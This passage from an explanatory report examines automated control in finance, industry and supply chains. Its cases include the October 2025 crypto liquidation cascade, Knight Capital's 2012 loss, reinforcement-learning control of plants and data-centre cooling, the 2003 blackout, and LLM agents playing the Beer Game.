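All these calculations depend on a price feed, often called an oracle, which supplies the collateral's price. A wrong price can trigger a sale even when the collateral's value has not fallen.

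### The cascade of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened additional 100% tariffs on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from $116,500 to $102,700 within half an hour, according to Chaos Labs (2025), a firm that managed risk for the crypto lending platform Aave.

Estimates of the forced sales differ by about a factor of two. The best-known total is $19 billion, a record according to *Crypto Volatility Triggers $2.5B in Bitcoin Liquidations* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. Proof of Talk, an industry site, reports that the BIS's Financial Stability Institute considers this a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. But *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, from the data vendor Amberdata, counts only $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next morning, including $3.2 billion in one minute.

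The best evidence on whether sales triggered further sales comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. Garcia Seuma estimated λ there by measuring how far each dollar of selling moved the price and how many dollars of forced sales each further price fall triggered. λ was 0.03 the day before the crash, peaked at about 0.2 in the first half hour of the crash, and fell back to 0.03 that night. So each dollar of forced sales triggered at most about 20 cents of further forced sales.

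A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million over almost 16 hours, which implies a λ of 0.12. This calculation counts all forced sales in the first half hour as part of the initial shock, so it would miss any chain reaction within that time. The price-based estimate is therefore more informative.

These figures suggest that the news pushed prices through many traders' liquidation points at about the same time, and that the forced sales then added modestly to the fall. Hyperliquid also had a backstop that took over failing positions without selling them on the open market. It absorbed 63% of the forced sales after the crash began, including $576 million of $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop would have a higher λ.

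The low λ applies only to Hyperliquid. Sales on one exchange push down prices on the others, so a chain reaction could spread between exchanges even if it is weak within each. Garcia Seuma's earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations, and without such data outsiders can't measure this effect.

The backstop protected the exchange partly at the expense of its successful customers. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more in profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. Some of those customers may have owned bitcoin and bet on a price fall as insurance. Their bets would have shown a profit in the crash while their bitcoin lost value, and closing the bets would have removed the insurance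 when it was most useful.

Chitra also proves that no auto-deleveraging rule can fully keep the exchange solvent, preserve its revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time. An exchange that protects itself by taking winners' profits may lose their future business. By late November 2025, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was down nearly 50%, while Binance's had recovered, though other causes could have contributed.

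### Wrong prices and forced sales

On Binance, the price feed made the crash worse for some customers. Traders could use as collateral tokens such as USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar. USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on some other platforms. The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* explains that Binance valued the collateral at prices from its own thinly traded market, so a local dip wiped out customers' margins and triggered forced sales. WBETH, a token that represents ether held on deposit, fell to about $431, although ether never went below $3,435, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*.

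Binance paid $283 million in compensation but denied that these tokens had caused the crash. *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (The Block, 2025) reports that the company dated the market's low to 21:20–21:21 UTC and the severe mispricing to after 21:36. Binance had an obvious interest in denying that the tokens were the cause. If its times are right, the faulty valuations came too late to explain the low but could still have forced customers who had survived it out of their positions.

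Pablo Azar and Jeff Garofano of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blame the design of USDe more than the feed. In Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), they explain that each USDe coin is backed by ether and an equal bet against ether. They say that when this arrangement stopped paying, holders redeemed their coins, and the issuer's software had to sell ether into a falling market. A reader commented below the post that the issuer didn't need to sell because it had over $9 billion in ordinary stablecoins available for redemptions. Azar and Garofano infer the effect from the coin's design and a contraction of more than 13% in its market value, but they don't trace individual sales, so the objection remains open.

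A price feed can also fail when markets are calm. In March 2026, a safeguard on Aave caused about $26.6 million of forced sales, according to the *Post-Mortem* (2026) by LlamaRisk, another firm that reviews risk for the platform. The sales involved wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest, so it is worth slightly more ether each week. Aave caps the exchange rate it accepts for the token to stop people from borrowing against a manipulated price. The cap starts from a stored rate and rises with the time since a stored date.

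Nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, and the correct rate was about 6% higher. An automated program called a Risk Agent tried to correct it, but a hard limit allowed a rise of no more than 3% every three days. The program still moved the date forward as if the full correction had gone through. That removed the allowance for time that had kept the cap above the market rate, and Aave's software began to value the collateral 2.85% too low. This forced sales from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

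It was the Risk Agent's first update. LlamaRisk argues that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault, and that outsiders can't audit the program because its code is private. Chaos Labs, which operated the program, accepted responsibility but called the fault a narrow edge case. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* cites about two years of reliable operation of the cap and thousands of safe updates across the company's systems. That record is relevant to routine updates, but it is weak evidence about a new program's first attempt to correct a rate that nobody had changed for a year.

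Users asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after a suspicious price drop. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. In a real crash, a pause would also prevent the lender from selling collateral while its value is falling.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Trading firms also use simpler controls, such as pre-trade checks and kill switches. A pre-trade check examines each order before it leaves the firm and can reject one that is too large, is too far from the market price, duplicates another order, or would take the firm's total exposure over a limit. To be safe, the firm has to count waiting orders as well as completed trades in its exposure, because all of those orders might go through. A kill switch stops new orders and usually cancels the waiting ones. Neither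 control closes positions that the firm already holds.

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed US shares, lacked effective versions of both on 1 August 2012, according to the US securities regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for different exchanges. In late July, technicians installed new code on seven of its eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg.

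The old function, Power Peg, was also broken. It originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. When customer orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending more orders without registering that the customers' orders had been filled. A kettle system would likewise keep ordering if deliveries never appeared in its stock count.

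Knight Capital's router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several warnings and controls that might have helped:

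| Warning or control | Why it did not stop the trading |
|---|---|
| 97 automated emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| A limit on order prices, 9.5% from the market | It did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, which included these 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected | Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders |
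| A screen showing the firm's positions | It raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic shutdown when losses passed a limit | It covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

The $2 million limit would have made the greatest difference, because the positions passed it within the first second if they built up at an even pace. Senior staff saw a large position accumulating when the market opened, but the account mixed shares from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

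The technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A kill switch would have been safer than this repair, because it works even if nobody has diagnosed the fault.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through an earlier error in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. A US rule already required brokers to have controls against such errors, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under that rule.

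### Speed against judgement

The failure at Knight supports the case for automatic limits. The people watching could not understand the position in time, but a connected limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand it.

Advocates also argue that automation avoids the delays caused by human hesitation. A trader with a large loss may want to wait for the price to recover, and a manager may be reluctant to overrule a trader who has been right before. A liquidation rule takes the decision away from both of them. The Defiant (2025) quotes Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, who wrote that on 10 October the platform had "operated flawlessly", selling $180 million of collateral in an hour with no human intervention. Hyperliquid's chief executive, Jeff Yan, reported no outages and no bad debt.

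Chaos Labs' figures mostly support Kulechov. Aave was left with only about $500,000 in bad debt and expected losses, and made a net profit of roughly $1.5 million from the event. However, some price updates arrived five blocks late, or about a minute on Ethereum. By then, the stored price of one token differed from its market price by 45%. Prices soon recovered, but Chaos Labs acknowledges that the delay could have caused more bad debt if prices had kept falling.

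Because prices recovered, some borrowers whose collateral Aave sold near the bottom might have been solvent again within hours if it had waited. One wrote on the platform's forum that he had lost his life savings. But if prices had kept falling, waiting would have left lenders with the loss. A low level of bad debt shows that the rule protected lenders. To judge whether it produced a better result overall than a cautious human risk manager, we would need to compare similar loans under both arrangements.

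### Risks that are not in the data

Value at risk works fairly well for ordinary price movements, because a firm can check it against its actual losses. If losses exceed a 99% limit on ten days in a year instead of two or three, the estimate is probably too low. Nobody could have calculated Knight's risk this way, because there was no history of old code restarting on an eighth server, and the volatility of the shares contained no information about it.

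The severity of a crash is hard to predict, even with plenty of data. Garcia Seuma studied seven large crypto cascades between 2022 and 2025 and found that none of three measures predicted how severe the fall would become: the amount of leverage, the fragility of the market, or the product of the two. A map of the prices at which traders' positions would be liquidated is a promising measure, but it hasn't been tested. Hyperliquid's records make it possible to build one, but they only go back to May 2025.

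Hard limits have an advantage here because they work without an estimate of how likely a failure is. A working $2 million cap would have stopped Knight's router whether the cause was old code, test data or a typing mistake. But someone still has to choose what to cap. Aave limited how fast the stored rate could rise but did not require it to match the date, so the rules allowed the resulting error.

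Instant settlement, which Swan expected to make finance safer, also leaves no time for anyone to notice and cancel a mistake. On 10 October, automation reduced the risk to exchanges and lenders, but borrowers and some profitable traders took losses that a slower system might have avoided or spread differently.

Leverage returned within a year. By early October 2026, open bitcoin futures were worth 3.2% of bitcoin's market value, compared with 3.7% before the crash, according to *Crash wie im Oktober 2025?*, a German market report. The report also found that traders were paying much less than in 2025 to hold leveraged bets on rising prices, a sign that the market was less crowded with buyers.

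## How automated controllers run plants and power grids

The machine that moulds the kettle's body melts plastic pellets and injects them into a steel mould. The plastic doesn't fill the mould if it is too cool and scorches if it is too hot. To prevent both, someone would have to adjust the heaters every second or so, and factories handed that job to automatic controllers long ago. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, traces the standard control method to 1922.

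### Four layers of control

A modern plant usually has four layers of control, which work at very different speeds:

| Layer | In the kettle factory | Typical pace | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Plans 4,000 white kettles for Tuesday, then 2,000 black ones | Hours to days | Which orders come first, and whether to accept the plan |
| Optimiser | Sets a target of 220°C for the plastic | Minutes | The costs and limits in the calculation |
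| Fast controllers | Adjust the heaters to hold 220°C | Seconds or less | Very little, unless they switch to manual control |
| Safety devices | Cut the power at 260°C | At once | The cut-off point, in advance |

Most fast controllers use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Suppose the plastic is at 216°C, so the error is 4 degrees. The controller might set the heater to

power (%) = 5 × error + 0.5 × accumulated error + 3 × change in error per second.

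If the errors of the past few seconds add up to 40 and the error is shrinking by 1 degree a second, the heater runs at 20 + 20 − 3 = 37% of full power. The accumulated error raises the power when the temperature stays slightly too low, and the last term reduces it before the plastic gets too hot. The formula only reacts to errors that have already appeared. Yokogawa notes that it works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, such as changes in the weather and the raw material.

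Safety devices should work even if every other layer has failed. An interlock, for example, keeps the moulding machine from starting until its guard is closed. A separate cut-off can stop the heater even when the optimiser's model is wrong or the controller has crashed. Nobody approves the shutdown, because waiting for approval would defeat its purpose.

During normal operation, people decide what to make and which limits apply, and the software does the rest. People return to the lower layers of control when something unusual happens. According to Yokogawa, experienced operators at many plants still have to stop the automatic control and enter values themselves when, for example, rain suddenly cools the equipment.

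### Model predictive control

A controller that looks ahead can avoid some of these interventions. Suppose the moulds share a tank of cooling water that must not get warmer than 20°C. It is now at 19°C. One machine is running and warms the water by 1 degree every five minutes, and a chiller can remove up to 2 degrees in that time. A second machine will start in ten minutes, and in the five minutes after that the water will gain 5 degrees. Model predictive control handles this as follows:

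1. The software predicts the water temperature over the next 15 minutes for different chiller settings.
2. It picks the cheapest sequence of settings that keeps the water at or below 20°C. Here only one sequence works, which is to run the chiller at full power for all three periods.
3. It applies the first setting and discards the rest of the plan.
4. Five minutes later it measures the temperature and starts again with a new 15-minute plan.

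| Controller | Now | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to errors and holds 19°C | 19°C | 19°C | 19°C | 22°C |
| Predicts | 19°C | 18°C | 17°C | 20°C |

The new measurement corrects errors in the model. If the tank is at 18.5°C after five minutes instead of 18°C, the lowest peak the chiller can achieve is 20.5°C, so no plan satisfies the limit any more. Either the scheduler delays the second machine or the water gets slightly too warm, and engineers have to decide in advance which the software should choose.

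They also choose how far ahead it looks. With a ten-minute horizon, the first plan would have ignored the second machine, and the water would have reached 21°C. In data centre cooling experiments, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) used a one-hour horizon and a new decision every five minutes, so the software planned twelve steps each time and carried out one.

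The method depends on a good model of the equipment, which someone has to build, check and keep up to date. Avoiding that work is a major reason for trying reinforcement learning, which can learn from a plant's own records.

### What a spare power plant costs

Grid operators solve a similar problem when they decide how much each power plant should generate. Suppose demand is 150 MW and there are three plants of 100 MW each. Plant A costs £20 per MWh, plant B £50 and plant C £80. If a, b and c are their outputs in MW, the software minimises

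20a + 50b + 80c, subject to a + b + c = 150 and no output above 100.

The cheapest solution is to run A at full power, take 50 MW from B and leave C off, which costs 100 × £20 + 50 × £50 = £4,500 an hour. But if A or B then fails, the other can supply only 100 MW, and customers are short of 50 MW until C starts up.

To prevent this, the operator can require C to stay on at its minimum of 10 MW:

| Plan | A | B | C | Cost per hour | If A fails |
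|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 MW | 50 MW | Off | £4,500 | 50 MW short |
| With C running | 100 MW | 40 MW | 10 MW | £4,800 | B and C each add 50 MW |

The second plan covers the loss of any one plant if the others can raise their output fast enough. Engineers call this standard N-1, meaning the normal system minus one key element. The plan does not cover the loss of both A and B.

Keeping C on costs £300 an hour, or about £2.6 million a year. The software can't calculate whether this is worthwhile because its formula contains no cost for a blackout, so without the extra requirement it will always switch C off. Suppose someone decides that an undelivered MWh costs customers £10,000, and C takes an hour to start. A failure then costs £500,000, and keeping C on is worthwhile if A or B fails more than about five times a year. At £60,000 per MWh, one failure a year is enough. Each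 plan is optimal for the problem as written, so the important decision is which costs and requirements to include.

### Two valves in a chemical plant

Reinforcement learning has directly controlled part of a working chemical plant since 2022. The plant, in Yokkaichi, Japan, belonged to the chemical company JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves control the liquid level and the supply of waste heat. Conventional controllers couldn't manage the valves when the weather changed, so before the switch to reinforcement learning, operators adjusted them by hand around the clock.

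Yokogawa trained its software on a simulator of the plant and then tested it against past and live data. *Yokogawa's "A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, describes a further stage in which operators typed the software's suggested valve positions into the control system themselves. The software moved the valves directly only after these stages, 18 months into the project, and did so for 35 days in January and February 2022.

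After a maintenance shutdown, the system ran for almost another year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The two companies reported no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). That figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. The companies measured it themselves and did not alternate between the software and the operators, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a year of stable running through temperature changes of about 40°C is good evidence that the software can do this job.

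During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. They could have switched back to the old controls at any time, but they had no way to tell a clever move from a dangerous one. Plant staff now rate the system's reliability at 100%, but a record from a single column can't establish that. They also count on being able to return to normal operation if something goes wrong, which will be harder if operators lose the skill of setting the valves by hand.

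### Cooling Google's data centres

Google moved from advice to control in a similar way, although its software sets targets for the fast controllers rather than replacing them. From 2016, a program recommended cooling settings and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. *MIT Technology Review's Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings at around 40% of cooling energy. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised that figure because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

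*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators asked for more automation because carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the new version, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. It discards any setting whose effects it can't predict with confidence or that would break the operators' limits, then sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system checks that choice against its own limits, and operators can switch back to the old rules at any time.

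Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. This comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of new equipment, different weather or changes in the servers. Gamble and Gao also say that they gave up some savings for safety by keeping the software within a narrow range of settings. The grid operator who keeps plant C running likewise accepts a higher cost for a safety margin that the software would not have left by itself.

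### A stronger test in two buildings

Google, its AI company DeepMind and Trane, which supplies building controls, later ran a better experiment on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial complex. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how the learning software and Trane's conventional rules ran the plants on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each changeover. The software used 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other.

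Those savings are smaller than the ones Google reported, but more convincing. The sites differ, so the gap doesn't prove Google's figures were inflated. Trane had also tuned its rules before the test, which made them harder to beat. The software saved less on hot days with high demand, because the equipment was already running close to capacity and the software had few choices left.

Every five minutes, the software scored about 100,000 combinations of settings. For each, it predicted the energy use and 24 readings that had to stay within limits, and added a margin for uncertainty. For example, if it predicted a water temperature of 6.0°C with an uncertainty of 0.3°C, and the margin was twice the uncertainty, it would treat the prediction as 6.6°C and reject the combination if the limit was 6.5°C. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest energy use, but sometimes it experimented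 on the occupied buildings by trying a less certain combination to learn from the result.

Early versions of the model had a serious flaw that ordinary accuracy tests missed. The old rules had used nearly the same settings all the time, so the model learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand and to ignore the settings. Its forecasts were accurate but useless for choosing a setting. The team found the flaw by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected.

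Writing down the limits was hard too. The facility managers could recognise when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. The final system had 59 limits on the settings, besides the 24 on the readings. Some of the managers' limits contradicted each other and left no permitted setting, so the researchers and managers had to work out together which ones were necessary.

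Newer evidence is still limited. Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14–21% in a working data centre in 2025, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review published in September, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. It also criticises researchers for often reporting how well a model forecasts without measuring the energy it saves, the same mistake that the test on the buildings' model exposed.

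*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for testing controllers of liquid-cooled computers, comes with a cautious plan for moving the controllers to real equipment. After tests on separate hardware, a controller would run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and logging its decisions while the old system stays in charge. It would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision. These stages would catch faults that show up in ordinary operation but could miss a fault that appears only in an emergency.

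### When the control room lost its alarms

Grid operators describe a more modest role for AI. *ERCOT's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in real-time operations as a source of insights and recommendations that help operators decide faster. But people who rely on software to make decisions are limited by the information it gives them, and one of the largest blackouts in history began with operators who didn't know their software had failed.

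On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened at FirstEnergy, the utility in Ohio where it started:

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing, as no alarm covered the alarm system itself |
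| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a line that switched off and on again | They have no alarm for it and don't follow it up |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Nothing; IT staff get an automatic page but don't tell them |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails | Nothing |
| 15:32 | A second line fails in the same way | Voltages are falling, but they don't know why |
| 15:41 | A third line fails in the same way | AEP tells them four minutes later |
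| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing is updating | The computer system has a serious fault |
| 16:06 | A fourth line fails and the blackout starts to spread | The system is in trouble |

Three power lines hit trees that had grown too tall, and all three were carrying less than their emergency limits. The software failure kept the operators from noticing that each line failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, but it did not cause the lines to hit the trees.

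After the first line failed, the grid no longer met the N-1 standard, and the rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to bring it back into compliance. The second line failed 27 minutes after the first. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy cut off no customers, though by then it may already have been too late.

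The operators had nearly an hour and a half between the loss of the alarms and the first sign that one of them understood the problem, far longer than anyone had at Knight Capital. They also had good information, because the rest of the system was still collecting accurate measurements and colleagues elsewhere kept phoning. But they took the absence of alarms as proof that the grid was fine and doubted the callers. When AEP rang again at 15:19, an operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarm. FirstEnergy had no simulator for practising emergencies, and its operators seldom shared what they heard with each other.

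When the first server failed, the alarm program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and brought it down 13 minutes later. IT staff restarted the first server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed it, but didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

For about 27 minutes in total, FirstEnergy also lost the program that automatically adjusts its power plants to match demand. The Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. Losing the means of supervising the grid did far more harm.

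The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. It had software that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes and tested what would happen if another line failed. Around midday an analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix a data error and forgot to turn them back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the software failed again because its data still listed a broken line as working. It was fully back in service at 16:04, two minutes before the fourth line failed.

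From then on, relays in the safety layer disconnected lines and power stations within seconds to protect them from damage, and each disconnection put more strain on the equipment still connected. These relays did not protect the supply of electricity. Some other utilities had relays that cut off a limited number of customers when the voltage fell too far, but northern Ohio had few such protections. They might have blacked out part of Cleveland without an operator's approval and kept the power on elsewhere.

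## What happens when automated systems interact

The relays that spread the 2003 blackout mostly worked as engineers had set them to. Orders, prices and even cheating can spread through automated networks in a similar way. Each system follows a rule that makes sense for its owner, but problems arise because the systems respond to one another's actions.

### How orders swell on their way to the factory

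Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a good deal, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. The executives called this growth in swings as orders pass from shops back to factories the bullwhip effect.

Ordinary ordering software can turn a small rise in sales into a larger rise in factory orders. Suppose a shop sells about 100 kettles a week and deliveries take two weeks. Its software averages the last five weeks of sales and sets a target of two weeks' demand, or 200 kettles. One week the shop sells 110. The average rises to 102 and the target to 204, so the software orders 110 kettles to replace those sold and 4 more to reach the new target. The wholesaler's software receives an order for 114 instead of the usual 100, does the same calculation and orders about 120 from the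 importer. The importer then orders about 127 from the factory, 27 more than usual, although customers bought only 10 extra. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the shop's average, and the shop orders only 96.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, put a number on this growth. If L is the delivery time and p the number of periods in the average, the shop's order is

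(1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that has just left the average.

If sales in different weeks are unrelated, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of sales is the sum of the squared weights:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a lower bound, because a shop that also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors will order more erratically still. With L = 2 and p = 5, the variance grows at least 2.12 times at each stage. If every company sees only the orders of the company below it, the growth multiplies. The book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, also gives the formula for a chain in which everyone sees what customers buy, where the delivery times of the stages add up instead:

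| Orders placed by | Variance compared with customer sales, no shared data | With shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 times | 2.12 times |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 times | 3.88 times |
| Importer | 9.53 times | 6.28 times |

Sharing the data removes about a third of the variance at the third stage. The rest remains even though all three companies use the same data, forecast and ordering rule.

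A smoother forecast reduces the swings more. With an average over 20 weeks, the variance grows by a factor of only 1.22 per stage, or about 1.8 over three stages. But the software then needs 20 weeks to respond fully to a real change in demand. More sophisticated forecasting can also make the swings worse. Chen and colleagues show that a shop's orders vary more when its software looks for a trend in sales than when it takes a plain average, even if no trend exists.

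The mathematics assumes that a company can return surplus stock for free. This is rarely true, but the researchers' simulations suggest that it matters little. The mathematics also leaves out three other causes of the bullwhip effect: ordering in large batches, stocking up during promotions, and ordering more than needed when a product is scarce. Automation could reduce the effect by shortening delivery times, but it could also increase it, because software that reacts strongly to the latest sales behaves as if p were small.

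### AI agents play the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, players acting as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how many cases of beer to order. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Business students have played the game for decades, and their orders have swung widely.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. Every week, each agent was told its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer and its last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. A case in stock cost $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case cost $1.00. An order took a week to reach the supplier, and the beer took two more weeks to arrive. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for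 four weeks and 8 a week after that, so the agents face only one unexpected change in demand.

For comparison, the researchers used results from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech, whom an earlier article by the same team, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, describes as undergraduates. The best agents cut costs by 80% compared with the average student team:

| Players | Average cost over 20 weeks |
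|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, an older model | $11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini, an older model | $7,093 |
| Student teams, average | $3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with customer sales data and a budget limit | $1,063 |
| Best student team | $696 |
| A small Qwen model, with customer sales data and a budget limit | $652 |

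The 80% saving depends heavily on the benchmark. The average covers only 11 teams, four of which did very badly. The best agents saved 62% against the median team and 6% against the best team. GPT-5 mini without extra help beat the average but had higher costs than the median team. But Long and colleagues left out a twelfth team, which had costs of $208,920, so the human average could have looked much worse. They also cite research in which experienced managers did about as well at the game as students. All the models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

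Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the game's basic ordering rules in over 25% of cases, according to the 2026 paper. The earlier article describes the same failure as giving the answer in the wrong format, which would stop an automated warehouse from ordering.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

Results can vary widely around the average cost. GPT-5 mini played 30 games of 25 weeks each, with identical customers and instructions. Its average cost was $3,927, but its worst game cost $8,644. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can order 8 cases in one game and 12 in another from the same position.

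Long and colleagues found that these differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. They call this "agent bullwhip". Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, it can occur without any change in demand. When customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, the factory's orders still varied widely between games.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose each agent misses its intended stock target by a random amount every week, with variance σ². An agent that orders one case too many this week will order one too few next week to get back on target. Each error therefore enters its orders twice, which gives them a variance of 2σ². The next agent treats the swings as demand and magnifies them by a factor Γ, then adds errors of its own. At stage k of the chain, the variance is at least

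2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹).

If agents aim for three weeks of forecast demand and give the latest order a 20% weight in the forecast, Γ is 2.6. Even when customer demand is constant, a typical error of one case then gives the retailer's orders a standard deviation of about 1.4 cases and the factory's orders one of about 7.5.

The researchers tried to reduce randomness with a common method, asking the model many times and taking the most frequent answer. Neither 10 nor 100 samples per decision reduced the variation. The researchers conclude that the agents had no stable ordering policy. The agents overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer that was already on its way, and all 100 answers can share these mistakes. This explains well why small differences grew, but less well why the most frequent of 100 answers still differed from game to game.

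Two other measures did work on Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the models:

| Version | Average cost over 25 weeks | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| With a budget limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| With further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The hard budget limit stopped agents from spending more than twice the value of total customer demand, which prevented panic buying after a shortage. In the shorter game, it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the experimenters knew total demand in advance. A company has to estimate demand, and if its estimate is too low, the limit could block the orders the company most needs in a real surge.

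The researchers had the model play groups of simulated games and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than in the group's other games. One shared model learned from all four positions in the chain. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A company that improves its own agent in isolation may therefore create problems for its suppliers.

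Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, found the same thing using a different method. They ran Beer Games in which one agent further up the chain used a more capable DeepSeek model than the other three. That agent's costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose. Costs were lowest when all four agents used the better model and shared information. The first result looks like a success to a firm deciding whether to buy a better agent, because the extra costs appear in other companies' accounts.

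### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders can react to each other within seconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within one afternoon. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, puts the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes a market in which traders were nervous and buyers were already becoming scarce. At 14:32, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

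That rule is reasonable if high trading volume means there are many buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. But if other programs start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has arrived.

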